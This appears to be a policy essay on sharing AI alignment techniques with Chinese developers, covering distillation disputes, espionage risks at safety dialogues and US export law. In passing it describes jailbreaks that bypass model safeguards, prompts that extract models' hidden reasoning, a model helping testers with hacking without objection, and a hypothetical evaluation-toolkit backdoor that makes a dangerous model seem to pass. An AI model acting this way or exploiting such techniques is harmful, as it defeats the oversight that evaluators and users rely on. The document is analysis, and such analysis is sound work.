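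Sharing an alignment technique that is already public would give away almost none of this lead. If the technique is secret, the loss is roughly limited to the time the recipient would have needed to find it alone. If Chinese engineers would have worked it out in six months, telling them now means the United States loses about six months' sole use of it, but the gain is also only six months of extra safety. The argument that Chinese researchers will find most methods anyway therefore reduces both the loss and the benefit, and doesn't by itself favour sharing. The decision still depends on the balance between safety and capability, which Sheehan proposes as a test.

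Sharing methods that Chinese companies would not look for, such as tests of whether a model will help users with pathogens, could have a safety benefit that lasts much longer than six months, provided that somebody uses them.

Some people want to protect the lead by means other than withholding alignment techniques. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic has urged tighter export controls because it thinks Chinese rivals are closing the gap by copying. Anthropic also published its Constitutional AI alignment technique for anyone to use. These positions are consistent if the lead depends mostly on computing power and capability research.

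### Better-behaved models for the army and the party

RAND's worry about controllable AI extends to China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Officers would be more willing to rely on AI agents trained to stay within their instructions.

Safety methods shared with Chinese companies might reach the PLA through military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of moving technology between civilian firms and the armed forces. Just Security, an American journal on law and security, argues that capabilities these companies extract from American models reach the PLA and the intelligence services this way. Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, rejects this kind of reasoning. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), he says Washington is forcing a link between ordinary corporate technology and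 the military to justify more sanctions.

The better reply is that an army with unreliable AI is also dangerous. If Stafford and colleagues' race model is right, sharing helps when an army would use the risky technology anyway, so the benefit depends on whether the PLA is holding back. After the November 2026 summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As he described it, the agreement stops AI from acting alone in major military operations, but it would leave the PLA free to use a more obedient model for intelligence analysis, planning or hacking. The objection to sharing methods of controlling agents therefore still has some force.

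The ideological objection is that alignment techniques can also train a model to censor. If a developer marks the official account of the 1989 Tiananmen protests as preferred over one that describes the killings, direct preference optimisation teaches the model to give the official account. With different preference data, the same loss function would teach it to refuse a request for a nerve agent. A developer using Constitutional AI could likewise replace Anthropic's principles with its regulator's list of forbidden subjects.

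Chinese companies can already teach their models party doctrine, as the China Media Project found when it asked the models about Uyghur culture. They would hardly need Western help for that, but Western help could make the doctrine harder to get around. A Chinese user could presumably ask about forbidden history with the kind of prompts that got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards. A training method that resisted those prompts would help protect the public from people seeking weapons, but it would also help the party keep facts from its citizens. Methods that remove dangerous knowledge from a model might, in principle, also remove knowledge of a political event.

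Training against jailbreaks ranks near the bottom of alignment techniques for capability gain, yet it may be one of the most useful to a censor. Still, the extra harm from sharing it is probably modest, because a Chinese company can filter political questions on its own service without changing the model, and anyone who runs a downloaded copy can train the refusals away. Sheehan notes that China designed its first AI rules to protect its existing controls on information, so those controls do not depend on better refusal training.

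### Safety talks as leverage over chips

Some American officials and analysts worry that Beijing will promise more safety testing, or agree to keep talking, in exchange for looser American controls on advanced chips. If Washington had come to value the talks, it might give up something more important to keep them going.

Sheehan, who supports the talks, takes this worry seriously. He writes that if looser chip controls are all that Chinese officials want, "we should walk away". He would stay for a serious exchange about risks, and he treats any binding agreement as a bonus. This position is easy to apply if Chinese officials openly ask for chips, but harder if they only hint that the next meeting might depend on chip access.

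The events of November 2026 don't suggest that Beijing has managed such a trade. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, according to the Chinese account, promised more cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* mentions a stronger lever for Beijing, its control over exports of gallium, germanium and other minerals that American industry needs. Because Beijing can withhold these minerals, it has less need to bargain with safety tests.

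The chips the United States will sell may also be worth less to Beijing than Americans assume. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and that China had ordered few of them. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks a "grand bargain" on AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations allow. He doubts that much cooperation is possible while China is close enough to believe it can catch up, but he thinks a dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

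Americans link the subjects too. Bessent said before the summit that he wanted a relationship built on "balance and reciprocity", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University (2026) points out that when Anthropic accused Chinese labs of copying Claude, it defended chip export controls in the same announcement. A Chinese official might reasonably wonder whether a Western lab that raises safety concerns is also making an argument about trade.

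The objection, however strong, applies to negotiations rather than publication. If a lab publishes a safety method, Beijing can use it without offering anything in return, and neither side can threaten to withdraw it.

### The distillation dispute

Accusations of copying have soured American opinion on helping Chinese developers more than any argument about alignment has. AI companies routinely use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, to make cheaper versions of their own models. Their complaint is that Chinese developers distill other companies' models without permission.

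Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used 24,000 fake accounts* reports that MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and mainly sought coding and tool-use skills. Anthropic says it traced one campaign to Moonshot by matching details of the requests to the public profiles of senior staff. OpenAI sent Congress a memo that month accusing Chinese companies of similar copying, and Google reported an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

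In an April memo, Michael Kratsios of the White House also accused organisations, most of them Chinese, of "industrial-scale" copying. In September the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, issued an advisory with the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* summarises its claims company by company. The agencies say that DeepSeek has copied from four American model families since late 2024, and that the $5.6 million figure for training its model left out the cost of the data it took. They say that Z.ai extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. They also describe resellers who hide where requests come from, and prompts that trick a model into writing out reasoning its maker meant to keep private.

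The advisory says all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web rightly notes that knowing about the activity is a weaker charge than directing it, and that the agencies said even that was only likely.

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't check the account records behind their figures. Chen and Li, writing in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, complain that the advisory offered no evidence. However, Reuters found some in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents, published in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. These describe researchers and companies using American models to produce training material. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and assembled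 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further. The documents make it hard to deny that the practice is widespread, but they don't establish who opened the fraudulent accounts or how much of any company's progress came from copying.

China's Commerce Ministry defends distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. It accuses Washington of a double standard and says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. The ministry has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses distillation as a reason to suppress Chinese firms. On the Trivium China Podcast, Kendra Schaefer identifies a newer Chinese argument, that a ban on distillation would be an unfair trading practice and a sign of American "technological hegemony". When American officials raised the matter privately in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts said they were open to acting against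 real theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitment, according to an American official cited by Reuters.

The Chinese answer is a fairly strong argument against banning the technique, but a weaker defence of fraudulent accounts. A company that publishes its model's weights invites others to build on them, while Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China and forbids this use in its terms. An American start-up that trains on a model DeepSeek gave away is therefore doing something different from what Anthropic alleges.

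### Does copying show that withholding fails?

Labs have trouble withholding a product they sell. Lawfare describes a grey market in which intermediaries forge identity documents for Chinese users and travel to poor countries to recruit people who can pass checks in person. AI companies, professors, students and hobbyists all pay for this access, so the market would probably survive if every company stopped distilling.

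Even so, copying may have limits. Kratsios doubts that distilled models will keep their abilities as American companies get better at blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and The Decoder suggests that distillation may help explain why Kimi K3 did poorly on the hardest hacking tests. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that Bessent went further, saying that because the Chinese distil American models "they can never get ahead of us". That is too confident, since a company can copy some skills and invent others, as DeepSeek did with GRPO.

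The copying also reveals little about secret training methods, because a company can't work out exactly how Anthropic trained Claude from Claude's answers, even millions of them. The answers it collects depend on its questions, so if MiniMax asked mostly about coding, it would have learned a lot about coding and little about when to refuse. The agencies accuse Moonshot of using millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT to build its Kimi models, and K3 then helped British and American testers with hacking without objection. If the accusation is right, the present arrangement lets American capabilities reach Chinese models without much of the American models' caution, which is an argument for sharing safety methods.

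If the accusations are even half right, though, a Western lab would be foolish to give these companies a confidential method and trust them to keep it secret or away from the army. Sheehan's approach is meant to work without trust, with each side judging how well the other understands a danger. Methods that would do little harm even if the recipient broke every promise could fit this approach.

### Objections to any sharing, and to some

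One objection to sharing applies to every technique that works, because a safer Chinese model is a better product. An American company that now wins customers because its models are harder to trick would lose part of that advantage, even if the technique added nothing to capability. This may be decisive for people who think China must not gain at all. The best answer is that Americans also use Chinese models, so better safety training in China would protect some of them too. Chen and Li report that nearly 200 American start-ups have asked their government not to cut off access to these models. Distrust is also an objection to sharing any technique, but only under arrangements that rely on promises.

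The other objections concern particular methods. The lead-time argument is strongest against sharing unpublished training recipes and methods for improving a model's reasoning, because these could speed up the recipient's progress. The military argument is strongest against methods that make agents more obedient, and the censorship argument against methods that make refusals harder to bypass. Sharing a test of whether a model helps people make pathogens avoids most of these objections, although its details could still be sensitive for other reasons. Sharing a test of hacking skill does not, because a developer could train on it and leave defenders less time to prepare.

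## How could scientific exchanges be used for espionage?

Scientific exchanges could also expose information that a Western lab does not intend to share. Researchers who meet to discuss safety know things that their employers want to keep secret, and a hostile intelligence service could use the meeting to get that information even if everything on the agenda is harmless.

### What a spy could do at a meeting

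The easiest method is elicitation, the intelligence term for getting people to reveal something in conversation without asking for it outright. Over dinner, someone who knows the field might deliberately get a small detail of a rival's training method wrong and wait to be corrected, or admit to a failed experiment and hope to hear about another. Each answer may be trivial, but an intelligence service can piece together answers from several people.

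A safety exchange makes elicitation easier than an ordinary conference does. A conference speaker talks for twenty minutes and takes a few questions. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025), from Tsinghua University's international security centre, describes more than 30 people spending two days together in Dubai. Organisers of such meetings want people to be frank, so refusing to answer can look like bad faith. Safety is also a hard subject to discuss without disclosing secrets, since even mentioning a test can reveal what a lab's models can do, as Guest and Williams warned.

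A spy at a meeting can also find out whom to approach later. Conference programmes and author lists already show who works on what, but a small dialogue can also reveal whose opinion the others defer to and who is unhappy at work. This advantage is modest, and organisers publish some of the information themselves. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025), from an unofficial dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing, names the members of both delegations.

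Recruiters probably do better at big conferences than at safety dialogues. At a conference they can meet hundreds of engineers in a week, some of whom want a new job. Many participants in a safety dialogue are professors and former officials who have never seen a lab's code. A dialogue suits a slower approach, in which a friendly contact offers a participant a paid lecture and later asks for information.

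Anyone who takes a laptop abroad risks having it copied in a hotel room or attacked through the venue's wireless network. That risk depends mostly on the country and much less on the subject of the meeting. But a small exchange makes targets easier to pick, because the host knows in advance who is coming, where they will stay and which of them work for a leading lab.

Bucknall and colleagues warn that a hostile participant could also hide a backdoor (a secret means of access) in software infrastructure that the two sides build together. An attacker may prepare for years, as an incident outside AI shows. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer noticed that logging in to some Linux computers took about half a second too long, and traced the delay to a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool. A volunteer had added it after more than two years of useful work on the project. Nobody has publicly established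 who the volunteer was.

A toolkit for testing AI models would be an attractive place for a backdoor, because developers run it on models they have not released yet. The backdoor might copy results to an outsider or make a dangerous model appear to pass. Publishing the code helps, but xz was backdoored even though its code was public. Ordinary conferences, and dialogues in which nobody writes software, don't offer this opportunity, so planted flaws are mainly a danger of joint research. The main danger of talks is elicitation.

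### An invitation to give a talk

One American prosecution shows how a scientific visit can serve as cover for espionage. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, used false names to approach employees of aviation companies and invite them to China, often supposedly to give a university talk. A GE Aviation engineer gave such a talk in Nanjing in 2017 and received a fee and his expenses. Xu later asked him for technical details of the company's engine parts, and then for a list of the files on his work laptop.

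By then the engineer was working with the FBI. Xu travelled to Belgium in April 2018 expecting to meet him, and police there arrested Xu. Beijing called the case a fabrication. A jury in Ohio convicted Xu of attempted economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison the next year. He returned to China in a prisoner exchange in November 2024.

The invitation gave Xu a reason to meet the engineer and start a relationship. It yielded little by itself, and the requests that mattered came months later. An AI safety exchange could start a relationship in the same way, but so could a trade fair or an email.

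### Joske's account of unofficial contacts

In *Spies and lies*, the Australian researcher Alex Joske argues that the Ministry of State Security has spent decades shaping how Western politicians, think tanks and officials see China's rise. He draws on classified Chinese documents and interviews with defectors and intelligence officers. He also says the ministry has used travel agencies, publishers and alumni associations as fronts.

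Joske's most relevant example is a vice-president of the China Reform Forum, a Chinese think tank. In The China Project's interview *How China's state security controls its narrative in the West*, Joske says that this man was a full-time state-security officer who presented himself to foreigners as a liberal scholar. American embassy cables published by WikiLeaks record him telling diplomats that China would inevitably move gradually towards democracy and would have to face the legacy of the Tiananmen massacre. The claim that he was an officer is Joske's allegation, not a court finding.

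If Joske is right, the officer was there to plant an impression. The Cipher Brief's *Book Review* notes that Chinese influence operations tend to target influential individuals, often through intermediaries. Similarly, a participant in an AI safety dialogue could persuade Western experts that Beijing is more worried about loss of control than it is, or that a certain company would use a shared method responsibly. A Western lab might later hand over files because of that impression, even though none left during the dialogue.

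Looking for intelligence officers may not be the best protection. Jeff Stoff, who once supported counter-intelligence work at the FBI and the Defense Department, told Congress that China acquires American technology and know-how by means that "rarely involve its security services" (Washington Times, 2025). If so, the person to worry about at an exchange may be an ordinary scientist with a legitimate job, whose employer wants to know what he learned.

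### How the Google secrets left

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres that train large AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential material in May 2022. He pasted it from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own cloud account. This helped him avoid immediate detection by Google, which logged file transfers from its network.

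Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing company, emailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. Ding later founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. Zhisuan wrote of Google's computing platform in one document, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company.

In December 2023, Google noticed that Linwei Ding, one of its engineers, was uploading more files from China. He said he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Late that month, Google learned that he had presented his startup, Zhisuan, at an investor conference in Beijing. It then searched his network history and discovered earlier uploads. A colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office door so that he seemed to be in California. The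 FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was booked on a one-way flight to Beijing.

The indictment describes no scientific exchange in either the uploads or the job offer. The files covered Google's chips, networking hardware and data-centre software, and none of the seven categories of trade secrets concerned alignment. Ding copied the files using his authorised access and a personal account, so cancelling every AI safety dialogue with China would not have stopped him.

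The case is still in the courts. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced that he had taken more than 2,000 pages for the benefit of the Chinese state. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria set aside the seven espionage counts in August because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit. He upheld the theft convictions.

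Chhabria's remarks about the theft seem inconsistent. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the phrase "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" from the August ruling. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he spoke of a "systematic, brazen effort" at sentencing on 1 September. He sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution.

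The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage convictions reinstated, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his own conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. At trial, his lawyers argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that he never meant to use them to benefit his company or China.

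In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan along with the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three linked firms, saying MiraclePlus had provided Zhisuan's first funding. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan. China's Commerce Ministry says the country's AI achievements have nothing to do with stolen secrets.

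There seems to be no documented case of a lab's secrets leaking through an AI safety dialogue. This is only mildly reassuring, since someone who let slip a useful detail may never realise it, and a government that noticed might keep quiet. The closest troubling precedent is the exchange programme between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories in the 1990s, which ended amid accusations of spying. But public evidence suggests that AI secrets leak through employees with access and fraudulent customer accounts, and those routes stay open whether or not anyone holds a dialogue.

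### What suspicion costs

The Justice Department began its China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Xu's conviction was one of its successes. It also prosecuted university scientists, often for failing to disclose Chinese posts or funding on official forms rather than for spying. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in September 2021. In January 2022, prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer who had been arrested a year earlier.

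The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, then head of its national security division, said it had fed a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently, although he had not found that bias drove the cases. The dispute has continued, and the civil-rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice submitted *Testimony of John C. Yang* (Yang, 2026) as written evidence for a House committee hearing on economic espionage in June 2026. The group asked Congress for precise enforcement based on evidence, and for an end to policies that confuse Asian Americans with foreign governments.

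Suspicion of researchers of Chinese origin harms AI safety as well as the researchers themselves. They are often the best people to run an exchange, because they speak both languages and can tell when a polite answer means no. If attending a meeting in Beijing could end their careers, they will stay away. Some might leave the United States, and a scientist who moves to China takes along far more know-how than anyone could get from him at a dinner.

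Beijing has similar fears. It created the Ministry of State Security in 1983, partly because it expected more foreign infiltration as the country opened up, according to China Leadership Monitor. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities worried that travellers might give away confidential information, or that Washington might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Those who did travel were told to report their plans beforehand and brief officials afterwards.

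### What the West can learn

Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, sees that two-way flow as a reason to keep talking. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), a South China Morning Post report, she calls dialogue a matter of national "self-preservation" because it shows where China is going with AI and what has succeeded or failed. She asks whether Americans want to cut themselves off from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

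Chu was speaking about talks with Chinese officials, and her argument is strongest for those talks. Chinese developers publish many of their methods and often their models, so an American engineer may not learn much in conversation that he couldn't read. The Chinese government is far harder to understand from outside. The situation is roughly reversed for a Chinese engineer, since American officials argue in public while the leading labs guard their training methods. The United States may therefore benefit more from dialogue among officials and policy experts, and China from dialogue among lab engineers.

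This use of talks has two problems. First, the diplomats who met the man from the China Reform Forum also thought they were gaining insight, but if Joske is right, he was giving them a prepared message, which they cabled home. A participant's claims about safety testing therefore need to be checked against evidence he doesn't control, such as independent tests of his company's models. Second, Chinese officials can also read Chu's words. If Americans praise a dialogue as a way to find weaknesses, Beijing has good reason to send people who know little and will say little.

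### What safeguards can stop

The United States and allies such as Britain and Australia publish guidance for researchers with foreign partners. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it typically requires researchers to consider whether somebody could misuse the work, whether a partner has military links and what political pressures the partner faces. Researchers may also have to check names against sanctions lists. These checks catch a partner who is openly attached to a military laboratory, but they would not catch an officer using a false name, as Xu did, or one whose cover was a real post at a think tank. Bucknall and colleagues also complain that few of these tools deal with the risks of specific technologies, so organisers of AI exchanges need rules of their own.

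A common rule is to agree on the agenda in advance and have each participant's employer clear it. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue spent part of its February 2025 meeting in Munich exchanging definitions of AI risks. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that the two sides proposed 20 terms and then each defined nine. It is hard to leak much when discussing definitions. A cleared agenda also prevents surprise questions in the formal session and gives a nervous participant a polite reason not to answer. It doesn't cover conversations at dinner, where elicitation works best.

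Organisers can also limit discussion to published material. This stops anyone handing over documents, data or code, and it reduces the legal risk, since US law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. But a skilful questioner can still get at unpublished details, because questions about a published paper lead naturally to what it left out. An exchange that kept strictly to published work would also teach Chinese developers little that was new to them, which is partly why it would be safe.

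When a meeting is held in a third country, as the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue was in Munich, neither government controls the hotel, the network or the border. Intelligence officers can travel too, as Xu did when he went to Belgium to meet his target, so travellers still need laptops with nothing on them. Google automatically limits network access for employees who visit certain countries, including China, Iran and North Korea, but a company with a similar list might not think to limit access for a trip to Munich.

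After a meeting, participants can report who asked them what. These reports come too late to stop a leak, but they can reveal a pattern if several people were asked the same odd question, and they may expose a recruitment attempt while it is still only a friendly email. They depend on honesty, and Ding signed a false report for Google, though most people who reveal too much in conversation have less to hide. The reports should be short and everyone should file them, because a lab that debriefed only its Chinese-born staff would repeat what made the China Initiative notorious.

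These rules don't protect either side from backdoors in jointly written software. To guard against them, each side has to review the code, build its own copy and run it on computers that hold nothing secret. A backdoor like the one in xz might still get past review, but an attacker would find little to steal.

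## What does the law let a Western lab share?

The main US rules on what a lab can share are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. They cover goods, software and "technology", meaning the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. They let a lab publish almost any alignment technique. They usually let it explain one in private too, but that depends on who the listener is, and the government can change the rules on this without notice.

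### Publishing

The EAR don't apply to published information. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explains that this holds for information of any kind, apart from some encryption software. Posting a paper or code on an open website counts as publishing, and so does sending a manuscript to a foreign co-author or reviewer if the author means to publish it. Anthropic therefore didn't need permission for DeepSeek's engineers to read its paper on Constitutional AI. Even a Chinese company on an American blacklist may read such a paper.

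A second exclusion covers fundamental research that has not been published yet, meaning research whose results scientists would ordinarily publish and share widely. Berkeley Lab, an American government laboratory, advises its staff that the exclusion applies only if the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no limits on publication or on the nationality of the team. If they meet these conditions, an American professor and a Tsinghua student can discuss unfinished results on jailbreaks.

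The exclusion in BIS's *§ 734.8 “Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* covers the results of research but not its inputs, so if a company lends a professor a confidential training recipe, the recipe stays under the export rules. A company's own results are also no longer covered if it decides to keep them private. A leading lab publishes some of its work and keeps the rest private, so an engineer may be free to discuss a method with anybody but not the settings for it.

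### Explaining something in person

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is an export. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and the rules treat it as an export to the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Someone with an American green card doesn't count as foreign. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* includes spoken and written exchanges, so explaining the technology at a whiteboard counts as a release.

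Not every export needs a licence. The Commerce Control List gives sensitive items a code and sets out which destinations require a licence for each. It covers technology for making advanced AI chips, so a lab would need a licence to explain that technology to a Chinese visitor. It doesn't cover methods for training a language model to behave. Items that fall under the EAR but aren't on the list are classed as EAR99, and an American company can send most of them to China without a licence.

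The main exception applies to organisations that BIS has put on its Entity List because it considers them a risk to national security or foreign policy. Sending them even EAR99 technology usually requires a licence. BIS added Huawei in 2019 and Zhipu, now Z.ai, in January 2025. An American lab that gave Z.ai an unpublished recipe would therefore need a licence, which it probably wouldn't get.

In September 2025 BIS extended the list to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, then suspended the extension for a year. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025), the extension was due to take effect again on 10 November 2026. A lab that wants to help a subsidiary of a listed company has to check whether BIS prolonged the suspension.

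### Closed model weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration put model weights on the export control list for the first time. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule) covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, about 300 times what OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3, but not open weights. Faegre Drinker, a law firm, notes that the rule also applied to certain weights produced outside the United States, and that BIS warned American cloud companies to watch for foreign firms that train a model through an American subsidiary and then move the weights to their home country.

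Nobody ever had to comply with the rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to prepare, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule and told officials not to enforce it (Thompson Hine, 2025). The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, formally removed the entry for model weights.

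The list therefore no longer names model weights. A lab still needs a licence to give them to an organisation on the Entity List, and BIS can still tell a single company in writing that it needs a licence for something the list doesn't mention. Even while it existed, the entry for weights didn't cover the methods used to align them.

### The June 2026 order

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's statement in Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality.

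Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used national security export controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a letter that the controls now covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to an Axios report summarised in The Nation Thailand's *US orders Anthropic to halt foreign access to top AI models*. The letter probably applied only to Anthropic, since the control list had no entry for using a model. Anthropic said the order gave no details of the security concern, but it understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* connects the jailbreak with safeguards against finding software vulnerabilities, and calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

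The department ended the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new regulation. The department's reasons for doing so are unclear. Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that it never explained the controls.

The order is a bad sign for exchanges on safety. A person who types questions into Claude receives neither weights nor source code, and lawyers had not generally considered such use an export. The wording was also broad enough to cut off Anthropic's foreign safety researchers and British government testers from the models they would need to examine. If a jailbreak did prompt the order, the order stopped many of the people best able to study the problem from working on it. A lab planning joint tests with Chinese researchers now has to allow for the possibility that a letter will end the work the evening it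 arrives.

### Renting chips for joint research

The November 2026 rule deals mainly with Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries' data centres. Chip suppliers and data centre operators now need a licence when a foreign data centre gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts that amount at the equivalent of 758 Nvidia H100 chips.

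The rule doesn't apply to discussing safety methods, because that uses no chips. It probably wouldn't apply to a small joint experiment either. A project running tests on 64 H100s would use about a twelfth of the permitted amount, and the rule's text doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. But the limit applies to the combined amount that all covered customers receive from a data centre or a linked group of them. If researchers rent a few chips in Singapore from an operator that already serves large Chinese companies, the operator may need a licence whatever the researchers are doing.

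Training a model carries more legal risk than testing one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the rule also requires a licence for using rented computing power to train or supply models for Chinese organisations. A large enough joint project that produced a safer model and gave it to its Chinese partner could therefore need a licence. The only exemption is for systems that recommend products or content, so safety research is not exempt.

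In guidance issued in May 2025, BIS said that supplying chips or computing power to train models for Chinese companies should raise suspicion of weapons or military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

The new rule may not survive a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and that it had lobbied for a law giving it authority over remote access. Congress has not passed that law.

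A separate Treasury rule has restricted American investment in Chinese AI, including joint ventures, since January 2025. It bans investment in ventures that will develop very large models. The merged American and Chinese lab proposed in Lawfare would need an exemption or a change in the rule.

### Bills in Congress

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced the most sweeping bill in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed American investors. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would ban imports of AI technology from China and exports of it to China. It would also forbid Americans to do AI research in China, or with Chinese universities and a wide range of other Chinese organisations. The bill makes no exception for safety, so it would end most of the joint research that Bucknall and colleagues describe. Individuals who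 deliberately broke the export ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

The Senate sent the bill to committee, and it has not become law. If it hasn't become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Hawley or another member would have to reintroduce it.

A narrower proposal, the SAFE Research Act, got further in Congress. It would deny federal research money to scientists who work with certain Chinese institutions. The House of Representatives included it in its 2025 version of the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final law. It would matter more to universities than to companies such as OpenAI, which can pay for their own research.

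The House passed the remote-access bill that BIS wanted, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), and senators have been considering other bills on tracking chips and reviewing licences. These bills concern computing power, and none would stop an engineer from explaining a refusal method. Congress has restricted cooperation with China in one field before. Since 2011, an annual budget provision has barred NASA from working directly with Chinese organisations without special approval.

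### Agreements between competitors

Competition law applies to discussions between labs, whatever country they come from. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Explaining how to train refusals doesn't restrain trade, but competitors at the same meeting might also agree on prices, release dates or a rule that no lab will launch a model until every lab has passed a test. Such a rule might improve safety, but a court could find it illegal because it limits what customers can buy.

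Refusing to share can also cause legal trouble. A lab may decide on its own not to serve Chinese customers, as several have. But if the leading American labs agreed not to deal with a Chinese rival at all, the rival might accuse them of a boycott.

American regulators said in 2014 that companies could usually share information about cyber threats without breaking competition law, which is a fairly close precedent for sharing jailbreaks. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, so lawyers have less to rely on for broader sharing.

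### Europe and Britain

The European Union's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 has its own control list and, like the American rules, exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research. The list covers advanced chips but has no entry for alignment methods. Sending listed technology abroad by email counts as an export.

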